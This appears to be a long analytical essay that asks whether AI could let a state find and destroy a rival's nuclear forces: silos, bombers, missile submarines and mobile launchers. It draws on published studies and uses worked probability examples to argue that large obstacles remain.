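Small errors in the assumptions can add up. Bunn and Tsipis began with an estimate that two Soviet warheads per silo would destroy 72 per cent of American silos, which was close to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's estimate. If accuracy was 10 per cent worse than expected, the attack destroyed 66 per cent. Similarly unfavourable errors in reliability, yield or silo hardness each had about the same effect, as did mild fratricide. If all these problems occurred together, the attack destroyed only 45 per cent. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that planners could predict only that the United States would lose between 50 and 90 per cent of its silo force, and that quoting a single figure was "grotesquely misleading".

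This objection is weaker now than it was in 1983. Bunn and Tsipis themselves warned that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some fratricide and bad luck, because a 10 or 20 per cent error hardly matters when a weapon is much more accurate than it needs to be. American missiles have since improved by at least that much. But greater accuracy doesn't remove the risk of a shared design flaw, and no country has ever exposed a working silo to a nuclear explosion or tested fratricide. In a study of American counterforce, Leitenberg (2026) still counts reliability, silo hardness, systematic aiming errors and fratricide among the main constraints.

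Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model leaves out the skill of the attacking forces, the quality of their intelligence and the possibility of launch on warning, which could leave the attacker hitting empty silos. They present the results more as evidence of a trend than as a measure of any one arsenal's vulnerability. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) objected that factual errors about the decline of Russia's forces completely undermined the conclusions of Lieber and Press's earlier work, which modelled a strike on Russia.

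Most critics of the 2017 article don't dispute that silos are vulnerable. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) accepts that accuracy has undermined hardening but finds the evidence on submarines and mobile launchers more speculative. In the exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), the critics argued that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. In an earlier debate, James Acton wrote that there might be a case for Lieber and Press's approach if the United States faced an enemy with a small arsenal made up entirely of missiles in silos. Neither Russia nor China has such an arsenal.

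I think the critics are right on the most important point, which is that an attacker must succeed against every part of a rival's arsenal to disarm it completely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the silos, an 80 per cent chance of destroying all the mobile launchers and a 50 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines. If the three are independent, the chance of complete success is only 38 per cent. Perfecting the attack on the silos would raise it to just 40 per cent.

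### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

Greater accuracy could also make a disarming strike much less deadly for civilians. An attacker with an inaccurate missile needs a large explosion close to the ground to destroy a hardened target, which spreads fallout over a wide area. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that a Soviet attack on American silos, with more than 2,000 such explosions, would cause 20 to 40 million civilian casualties. A more accurate weapon can be much smaller and explode high enough to produce little fallout.

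Lieber and Press used American government software to compare two ways of attacking five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea. In the simulated traditional attack, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploded at ground level and killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. In the alternative, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploded in the air, and Korean deaths were comparable to those from conventional operations as long as the sites were outside cities. Both attacks had a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying each target. At exactly 95 per cent, though, the chance of destroying all five would be only 77 per cent, so even this small attack might leave North Korea with weapons to retaliate with.

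Lieber and Press warn against trusting the precise casualty figures, partly because the wind changes, but they say the small bombs produce so little fallout that its direction hardly matters. The choice of North Korea as the target does matter, because the small weapons in the example are bombs dropped from aircraft, which would take hours to reach silos deep inside Russia and would have to get past Russian air defences. A rival could also move its weapons closer to cities, although Lieber and Press think this would make the weapons easier to watch.

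Conventional weapons would reduce the deaths further, but they leave even less room for error. In their 2016 article, Lieber and Press noted that the most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of about three to five tons of TNT, compared with roughly 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon must therefore hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather could make it miss. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) studied how close a weapon must land by comparing the ground motion from nuclear explosions with that from conventional weapons that burrow into the earth. Lieber and Press later claimed that conventional weapons can destroy most types of counterforce target, a claim criticized as too broad and unsupported in a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society.

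### What AI could add against fixed targets

Silos and air bases don't move, and satellites have photographed them for decades, so an attacker hardly needs AI to find them. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that this makes a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Most bombers are then on their airfields, most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port, so the attacker has only a few submarines to find at sea. In this scenario, AI speeds up military research, including work on missile guidance, and a large missile defence intercepts missiles launched by the surviving forces.

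Better guidance would probably add less than this suggests, because the best missiles already seldom miss a silo when they work. It would matter more if an attacker wanted to use smaller warheads or conventional weapons. Against silos, greater reliability would help more. If an attacker sent two warheads to each of 200 silos and each warhead had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, two silos would survive on average, and the chance of leaving none would be 13 per cent. Raising each warhead's chance of success to 95 per cent would cut the average to half a silo and raise the chance of leaving none to 61 per cent. AI might improve reliability by using test data and manufacturing records to find faults that engineers had missed. It might also help an attacker tell which silos contain missiles, if the rival had built extra silos as decoys.

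But AI can't replace all the missing tests with simulations. A simulation of a silo under nuclear attack has to start from measurements, and Bunn and Tsipis found that the nuclear tests before 1963 had produced very few measurements at the pressures needed to break a modern silo. If the simulation overestimates the damage to one silo, it will probably do the same for every other silo of that design. Pimpale accepts that even extremely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments. A country with highly automated factories could afford hundreds of test flights, which would give it much better evidence of its missiles' reliability, but its rivals would notice the flights and have time to respond.

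### Bombers on their bases

Bombers are much easier to destroy than missiles in silos, because even a small explosive can wreck an aircraft parked in the open. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had hidden in trucks and driven close to the runways. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said that AI helped drones continue towards their targets when they lost contact with their operators.

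Ukraine said its drones had hit 41 aircraft, about a third of Russia's bombers able to carry cruise missiles. American officials estimated that they had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The attack showed that a country can cheaply destroy part of a rival's nuclear force without nuclear weapons. But even by Ukraine's count, about two-thirds of the bombers survived, so the attack fell far short of the success rate a disarming strike needs. Results also varied between bases. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at Belaya and at Olenya in the Arctic. A truck heading for a base in the Far East reportedly caught fire before it could release its drones, and one such accident could leave every aircraft at a base intact.

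Bombers are safer when a country expects an attack. During the Cold War the United States kept some of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. Soviet submarine missiles could reach the airfields quickly but were too inaccurate to destroy silos, while the land-based missiles that could destroy silos took about half an hour to arrive. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that explosions at the airfields would have warned the United States to launch its silo missiles before the land-based missiles hit them. Accurate submarine missiles have since eased this timing problem for an attacker, and the United States ended its constant bomber alert in 1991. But in a crisis it could still spread its bombers across many airfields or put some in the air, and an attacker would then have to find them instead of striking a few known bases.

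## Could AI find ballistic missile submarines?

An attacker that destroyed every silo and airfield would still have to destroy the submarines at sea. Missing even one could ruin the attack, since an American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles with several warheads each. But there may be few submarines to find. A worked example in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) has five Russian and five Chinese missile submarines at sea.

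### Why submarines are hard to find

Light and radar, the usual means of finding large vehicles, are of little use underwater. Seawater absorbs radar waves almost immediately, and even a laser reaches only a few hundred metres down. MIT notes that the technologies that can pick out human-made objects on the seabed work through less than 1,000 metres of water, while the ocean averages about 3,700 metres deep.

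Sound travels much further, so navies mostly rely on passive sonar, or listening with underwater microphones. Submarine builders have responded by isolating machinery from the hull and designing quieter propellers. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

The sea is noisy, and the noise level keeps changing. In the deep central South China Sea, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, growing ship traffic has been raising it by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. Stefanick points out that such variations can shorten the range of passive sonar more than decades of submarine quieting have.

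The area to search is also very large. Stefanick estimates that Russia's missile submarines patrol about 3 million square kilometres of sea, China's about the same, and America's tens of millions. An American submarine could hit Beijing from most of the Pacific or Indian Ocean with the Trident II missile, which has a range of about 12,000 kilometres according to Coy (2025), *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis.

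Searching so much water produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navy divides 3 million square kilometres into 30,000 squares, five of which contain a submarine. Its sensors detect a submarine 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty squares. One complete search gives four or five real detections and about 300 false ones. Making the sensors less sensitive would cut the false alarms but also miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off by separating signals from noise more accurately, but it can't remove the trade-off.

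### From one detection to a whole fleet

After detecting something, a navy has to work out whether it is a missile submarine, an attack submarine, a decoy or a natural sound. It then has to track the submarine, because a position soon goes out of date. According to pimpale, a one-megaton depth charge would destroy a modern missile submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could leave that circle in about 22 minutes. After six hours, it could be anywhere in an area of 11,000 square kilometres.

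Tracking software joins successive detections into a likely path. If there are too many false alarms, it also joins those into paths that look just like the real ones. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, such software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. This is an important limit on what AI could do, because the remedy is better data, which requires more or better sensors.

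In Stefanick's worked example, ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each of which stays in its own known area of 600,000 square kilometres. The hunters travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and face no interference. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all in 63 days.

Moving submarines take longer to find, because they can move into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding each one within t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. At that point, the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. The table extends the example to longer detection ranges.

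| Detection range | Days for a 95% chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all five within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | about 180 | about 10% |
| 20 km | about 90 | about 45% |
| 50 km | about 37 | about 96% |

A fivefold improvement in range would therefore shorten the search a great deal, but it would still take weeks, and the hunters would have to follow each submarine they found until they found the rest. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five within a day, they would have to search nearly 300 times as fast as in the original example.

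### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States avoided much of this searching during the Cold War by detecting Soviet submarines on their way to patrol. In the 1960s and 1970s Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS there. In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles, so SOSUS could give a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then closed in.

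Longer-range missiles later allowed the Soviet navy to keep its submarines near home in "bastions", waters that its own ships, aircraft and mines could defend. The Americans followed them there, using attack submarines, microphones towed behind ships and taps on Soviet communication cables, in what Cote's *The Third Battle* calls a "silent Cold War struggle". Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American attack submarines followed the Soviet submarines that were at sea, and Jeremiah was confident that the Americans could do something "quite serious" to the Soviet force at short notice.

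This record shows that a navy can track missile submarines for long periods, although it doesn't prove that the Americans could have destroyed them all before any fired. The tracking depended on American submarines being much quieter than Soviet ones. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a submarine following another has to manoeuvre to work out where its target is. To do this for weeks without being noticed, it has to be quieter than the target and at least as fast.

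That advantage has shrunk. In 2021 an American general said Russia's latest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence has assessed that Russia's new Borei-class missile submarines are only slightly noisier than the cruise-missile submarines. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in service in 2022.

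### What AI could add to sonar

AI is most promising for passive sonar, because navies already collect more sound than people can analyse. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the British naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argued that the main difficulty is sorting through messy data, not a shortage of good sensors. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced sonar, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. A real threat to missile submarines is therefore highly unlikely in the coming decades.

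Stefanick's review of the research suggests why the gains might be modest. Neural networks work best when combined with physical models of the ocean, and their performance still falls when the signal is weak relative to the background. It is also unclear how well a system trained in one place and season would work in another. A defender can record its own waters year-round and knows where its ships are, so it can collect much better training data there than an attacker can.

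A Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Taiwan, estimated that an American sonar array towed behind a ship could detect a fast Chinese submarine up to 49 kilometres away, but a slow one only at 1 to 6 kilometres. Missile submarines normally move slowly on patrol, so the shorter distances apply to them.

Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the most powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from further away than the sonar can detect it, and move away. The pulses also reveal where the searching ship is, which is a serious problem in hostile waters but much less of one for a navy protecting its own coast.

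### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Navies have used this effect to find submarines since the Second World War, but it weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. The Canadian company CAE claims a range of 1,200 metres for its detector for US Navy helicopters. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of individual atoms or electrons to measure magnetic fields more precisely, and an article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that they could in theory detect a submarine tens of kilometres away.

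Coy's calculations make this look optimistic. A sensor good enough to measure the magnetic fields of the human brain would have a range of about 10 kilometres, and only without other magnetic disturbances. In one experiment with an aircraft-mounted quantum sensor, random disturbances of about 0.01 nanotesla remained even after processing. Putting that figure into Coy's formula gives a range of less than 3 kilometres. AI might filter out more of the noise, as Coy acknowledges, but even with a range of 10 kilometres, covering the world's oceans would take about a million floating sensors.

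### Looking for submarines from space

Satellite radar can't reach a submerged submarine, but it might detect the disturbance its wake makes at the surface. American and Soviet scientists studied this idea extensively from the 1970s onwards. Chinese researchers have since simulated the effect, and their results agree with the published American ones. Radar can sometimes pick up the wake of a fast, shallow submarine, but the chances drop sharply if the wind is strong or if the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep.

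Lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, works just as well on slow submarines as on fast ones, but it is limited by depth and cloud. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* cites an American system that reaches 200 metres below the surface, and a projection of 500 metres for Guanlan, a Chinese satellite project. A satellite that could reach that deep would probably cover most of the depths at which missile submarines operate. But clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

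Lidar also has to search the ocean in very narrow strips. Stefanick calculates that a satellite in low orbit would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to place three of them across a 10-metre-wide submarine. A single beam covering a strip that wide would need about 500 days above a bastion to scan 3 million square kilometres once. A constellation with a thousand beams overhead could do it in half a day, though any object of about the right size would raise a false alarm.

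### Seabed networks and underwater drones

Seabed microphones can listen for years, and City St George's describes a technique that could turn ordinary internet cables into vibration sensors. Such networks are most useful where submarines must pass through narrow waters. They are also much easier to install, power and repair near home. This is the basis of Stefanick's main argument that the same technology will protect missile submarines in nearby waters sooner and more cheaply than it will threaten distant ones.

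An attack submarine searching a bastion risks being found itself, because it will sooner or later pass near one of the defender's sensors. The defender can make this happen sooner by installing more sensors. If the sensors find attack submarines at three times the rate at which attack submarines find missile submarines, the defender will find the attack submarine first three times out of four. Even if the attack submarine finds a missile submarine first, the missile submarine can lead it past a friendly sensor, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

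Underwater drones are cheaper than attack submarines, and a navy could risk losing them. Their main weakness is endurance. A Chinese study estimated that an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power system would let a large drone travel for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering 2,780 kilometres. At twice that speed, it would last little more than a day. Diesel-powered drones can run for longer but are noisy.

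Drones could take turns following a submarine, but each would have to signal to the next without being overheard. Stefanick assumes a signal range of 10 kilometres, though a signal that carries that far is probably already too loud to be secret. Since nobody knows where the submarine will go, there must always be another drone within 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would therefore take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Better AI could steer the drones and mass production could make them cheaper, but neither would change how far a quiet signal carries.

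### Would these methods work together?

Pimpale accepts that none of these methods is enough alone, but argues that a country far ahead in AI could combine them, because much of the work is software, which AI can improve quickly. If AI also made satellites and drones much cheaper, the country could build the whole system in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to produce a new class of submarine.

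There is a good case for combining sensors, because it reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent false alarm rate produced about 300 false alarms across 30,000 squares. If radar and lidar each had that rate, and their errors were independent, only about three squares would falsely trigger both. But a submarine would also have to trigger both, and if each sensor had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that both would do so would be only 25 per cent. The errors would also not be independent if a decoy imitated several features of a submarine.

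The next step depends on the weather. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day. If five submarines are in separate areas with independent weather, and the sky over each is clear half the time, all five areas will be clear on about one day in 32. If each is clear only a fifth of the time, that falls to about one day in 3,000. The attacker could instead find the submarines one at a time and have drones follow them, but the drones would need to remain unnoticed for weeks, often in waters full of the rival's sensors.

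Building the system could also reveal the plan to a rival. Pimpale suggests secretly adapting a communications constellation such as Starlink to work as radar, but concedes that the secret might not last. The rival could respond without building new submarines, by sending more of its existing ones to sea, keeping them slower and deeper, and adding decoys and jammers. Pimpale also suggests detecting neutrinos, particles from a submarine's reactor that nothing can block. A practical detector would probably depend on a quantum effect that Pimpale acknowledges may not be physically possible.

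Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and Stefanick comes from an assumption about AI. Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay secure for at least 20 years, partly because the United States, China and Russia will probably improve their sensors in parallel. Transformative AI could make that assumption wrong by giving one country decades of progress that the others lacked. The defender would still have an advantage from operating close to home, and seawater would still block radar. But limits on the number, cost and endurance of sensors are much less likely to hold, and they rule out many of the proposed systems today.

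### American submarines

American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they can reach the open ocean without passing a rival's coast. Stefanick considers them "essentially invulnerable" at sea. They usually patrol without escorts, though, so a rival that found one could follow it with less interference than the United States would face when following a rival's submarine in a bastion.

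Lieber and Press argued in a 2017 article that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were making submarines easier to find. The critics' objection in Snyder and colleagues holds for the American fleet, but it doesn't settle whether the United States could threaten other countries' submarines.

Some analysts are much less confident about the American fleet. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* warned that new detection methods would not depend on the noise a submarine makes. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from Australia's National Security College, concluded that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s and that avoiding detection might become impossible. These forecasts rely more on the general improvement of sensors than on what each sensor could do against a slow, deep submarine.

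China's "Transparent Ocean" programme has added to the worry. It includes Guanlan, which Chinese scientists presented as a step towards a transparent ocean down to about the thermocline, the layer where the temperature drops sharply with depth. But the scientists plan to measure things such as water clarity and the amount of plankton, and these measurements don't require the frequent, closely spaced observations needed to follow a submarine.

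China also has openly military plans. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer web of sensors for tracking submarines continuously, and reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an exercise in August 2025. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles say such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Kaushal and Edward Black, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sound of each target. China could collect some of that data near its own coast, but American missile submarines do not need to go there.

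### Russian submarines

Russia keeps most of its missile submarines in the Barents and Kara Seas and in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, so the United States knows roughly where to look but has to search defended waters. Some of the northern waters are under ice, which blocks satellite radar and lidar. Russia is also reportedly building a seabed sensor network called Harmony. One of its design bureaus has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometres.

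But the Northern Fleet's bases are close to NATO. Some are within 200 kilometres of Finland, which joined the alliance in 2023, and Norway operates seabed sensors further along the route to the Atlantic. The short distance and the sensors make it easier for NATO to pick up Russian submarines as they leave port, as American forces did in the Cold War to avoid a long search. Russia can respond by checking whether each departing submarine is being followed and by keeping it inside the bastion.

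### Chinese submarines

China's missile submarines are probably the most exposed of the three fleets. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that they were noisier than Russian Akula-class attack submarines, although newer versions seem to be quieter. They patrol mainly in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so a submarine there can't dive far enough to hide its wake, and lidar may be able to reach it on a clear day. The South China Sea has much deeper water. To reach the open Pacific, the submarines would have to pass American and Japanese sensors in places such as the Miyako Strait.

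Satellites might therefore help the United States find some Chinese submarines even if they were useless against American ones. But China is quickly improving its defences. In 2017 it announced plans to spend about $300 million over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's wider undersea build-up was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

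Because Chinese submarines would be hard to find in a crisis, Fanell proposed following each one from the moment it left port, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. The United States would have to do this constantly, using attack submarines that it would also need in a war over Taiwan to stop a Chinese invasion fleet and protect American aircraft carriers. Cheap, capable drones could take over some of that work, but they would have to follow the submarines through the waters where China has the most sensors.

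## Could AI find mobile missile launchers?

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, because light and radar waves pass easily through air. A satellite can photograph a launcher on an open road in daylight, but the photograph soon goes out of date. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to know where every launcher will be when the warheads arrive. Most launchers stay in garrison in peacetime, so tracking matters most for the few on patrol and the many more that a worried government would send out in a crisis.

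### The time between looks

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction. After an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is about 310 square kilometres. The search area is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since it was last seen, so halving that time cuts the area to a quarter.

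A launcher is too heavy to drive just anywhere, so the size of the search depends on the roads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated that China's DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes with its missile. If it drives for an hour at 20 kilometres an hour, in either direction along a single road without junctions, there are 40 kilometres of road to search. Halving the interval only halves that distance, to 20 kilometres. But every junction adds roads the launcher might have taken, and in a dense network the total length again grows roughly with the square of the time. At China's average road density when Li wrote, the one-hour circle would contain about 210 kilometres of road and the half-hour circle about 50.

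Li used this reasoning to ask whether 20 Chinese launchers could survive just by moving. Li assumed that the United States knew where each launcher was when it fired its submarine missiles, that the missiles took 14 minutes to arrive, and that a warhead would destroy any launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. Destroying a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would take about eight warheads on an average road network and 16 on a very dense one. The United States had more than 1,600 suitable warheads on its submarines, so it could have destroyed all 20 launchers.

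The answer changes if the last sighting is old. The table applies Li's formula for average roads to sightings of different ages.

| Age of the sighting when the attacker fires | Warheads per launcher at 20 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 9 |
| 15 minutes | 9 | 35 |
| 1 hour | 57 | 226 |

If 20 launchers can move at 40 kilometres an hour and were last seen an hour ago, destroying them would take more than 4,500 warheads. A sighting can be an hour old because no satellite has passed over since, or because nobody has looked at the image yet. AI could almost eliminate the delay in examining images, which is probably its most valuable contribution to finding launchers.

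### Watching from space

Ordinary satellite cameras can't watch an area constantly because darkness and cloud block their view. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that such cameras can see a given place on land only about 30 per cent of the time. They checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have observed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

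Radar works at night and through cloud. Imaging radar takes pictures of the ground, but it can cover a large area only at low resolution. Moving-target radar picks out vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the reflected waves. It loses a launcher that stops or drives at right angles to the line between it and the satellite. Li calculated that a launcher holding a steady course at 20 kilometres an hour could disappear in this second way for 36 to 100 seconds. If it turned at a busy junction during that time, the radar operators might not know which reappearing vehicle was the launcher.

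Buildings, hills and trees also block radar. Li estimated that a satellite would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a launcher on a road beside three-storey buildings or a steep hillside, and almost no chance if there were trees on both sides. A cover shaped to deflect radar waves would also make a launcher harder to detect. The United States was then planning a system of 21 radar satellites. If the cover made a launcher look a fifth as large to radar, the same coverage would take 50 satellites, and if it made the launcher look a fiftieth as large, 200.

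The most thorough modelling is in Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*. MacDonald designed radar satellite constellations, repeatedly simulated how well they would detect launchers, and modelled attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Countermeasures that were cheap or already available could still defeat it. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

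In a later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other researchers had underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assumed that crews would use their launchers badly. According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), satellites follow predictable orbits, so a good crew can hide when one is overhead and drive when none is. If the gaps between satellite passes last tens of minutes, a launcher could travel tens of kilometres unseen. Each gap adds to the attacker's uncertainty, and the attacker has to track the whole force for days or weeks, because some launchers will be hiding on the day it wants to strike.

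Even a large constellation leaves such gaps. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, which found that observing a given area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 radar satellites at about $1 billion each. A launcher that moved only during the six unobserved hours each day could still travel 120 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour.

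### Cheaper satellites and faster analysis

The high cost of these systems is the part of the case most likely to go out of date. According to Fetter and Sankaran, putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, and could fall to $500 on its successor, Starship. Radar satellites have shrunk as well. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5–10 million. At Falcon Heavy's price, launching one would cost about $130,000, so further cuts in launch prices would hardly change a satellite's total cost.

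The small satellites save less money than their unit price suggests, because each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 study. Building a hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the one large satellite they would replace. The attacker gains more frequent looks and a constellation that is harder to destroy.

Mass production could make a much bigger difference. SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites cost about $250,000 each. If highly automated factories could build small radar satellites at that price, 10,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion. They would survey as much ground as 100 of the large ones, more than the 88 needed for 75 per cent coverage. Transformative AI could therefore remove the main financial obstacle, although the owner would also have to process the data and keep replacing satellites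 as they wore out.

Governments are already moving towards large satellite constellations. The US Space Development Agency has begun building networks of small military satellites, and Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years to improve its surveillance and targeting.

Image analysis used to be another obstacle, because people can't study pictures of every road several times an hour. Automation can reduce this work. *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data*, published by Tearline, used free radar images and a basic cloud-computing workflow to track large ships near the North Korean port of Nampo between 2015 and 2025 with high accuracy. But ships on a river are much easier to pick out than a launcher whose crew is trying to hide it.

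The analysts Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson doubted that AI could find launchers, because too few pictures of them existed to teach it to tell them from commercial trucks. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that AI would not work alone. Governments can collect their own training data, and analysts can check a suspicious vehicle against other intelligence. The shortage of pictures matters less now that developers can also train software on computer-generated images. However, more training data won't help if the launcher looks the same as a truck.

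Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, makes the strongest case for the attacker. He expects the breakthrough to come from combining satellites with drones, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants, and thinks AI will be necessary to direct these sources and find targets in their data. A hacked roadside camera, for example, might spot a launcher when no satellite is overhead. His argument is a serious reply to studies that consider only radar, but this kind of surveillance works best where roads have cameras and soldiers carry phones. A government that suspects it is being watched this way can ban phones on patrol and send its launchers through forests.

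### Decoys, tunnels and attacks on satellites

Launchers can also be disguised as civilian vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

Decoys use up the attacker's warheads. If each of Li's 20 launchers had ten convincing decoys, the attacker would face 220 targets. At eight warheads per target, it would need 1,760 warheads, about as many as the United States had deployed in total when Kallenborn wrote. Decoys can imitate radio traffic as well as vehicles. AI could generate realistic transmissions, and Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple and cheap to deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one.

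Camouflage netting can disguise a parked launcher's heat and shape. Tunnels hide launchers completely, but satellites can spot the digging, and an attacker can watch the entrances or try to block them.

Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed to cover the area it could have reached, but it also makes the launcher easier for moving-target radar to detect. Li therefore recommended that China move its launchers occasionally in peacetime, slowly and under cloud cover, and then hide them again. China could keep the warheads in storage and move them separately, which would be safer than driving armed missiles around the country but would give an attacker another set of sites to look for.

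A defender can also attack or jam the satellites. Burdette, writing in 2025 about a possible war over Taiwan, argues that people exaggerate this danger by asking whether a single satellite would survive instead of whether the constellation could still do its job. A constellation of hundreds or thousands of satellites can lose many and keep working, and its owner can launch replacements.

But a constellation that tracks launchers needs unusually reliable coverage. Half an hour without radar could let every launcher change position, whereas a communications network would still be useful after an outage that long. The defender could cause such a gap without destroying any satellites, by jamming the radars over the areas where its launchers operate. It could also jam some empty areas, so that the jamming didn't reveal where the launchers were. A nuclear explosion in orbit might disable many satellites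 at once, but it would harm other countries' satellites and could start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

### Does AI help the hider as much as the seeker?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help states deceive each other as much as it helps them detect each other. He also argues that some search problems will remain intractable, meaning the computing they require grows too fast for any realistic machine to solve them completely.

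The argument that tracking launchers is computationally intractable is the less convincing of the two, because an attacker doesn't have to check every possible route. A launcher that passes ten junctions, with two ways onward at each, could have taken any of 1,024 routes, and tracking many launchers among thousands of lorries multiplies the possibilities enormously. But the attacker can learn the crews' habits and concentrate on the most likely routes, and approximate methods often work well on problems that no computer can solve exactly. Crews can respond by choosing their routes at random.

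Missing information is a firmer limit. If two identical-looking lorries, one carrying a missile, drive into a tunnel and come out ten minutes later, an AI cannot work out from the pictures which one has the missile, however much computing power it uses.

Geist's argument about deception is strongest when both sides have similar AI. A state with much better AI might notice that a decoy accelerates too quickly for a 56-tonne vehicle, or that it never needs refuelling, and its rival might not know which mistake to correct. The rival could still hide launchers under trees, in tunnels and in the dark without advanced AI. It could also save its best deceptions for a war. As Fetter and Sankaran point out, the attacker could not then be confident that its software would work, and the run-up to a nuclear war would probably leave no time to learn from mistakes.

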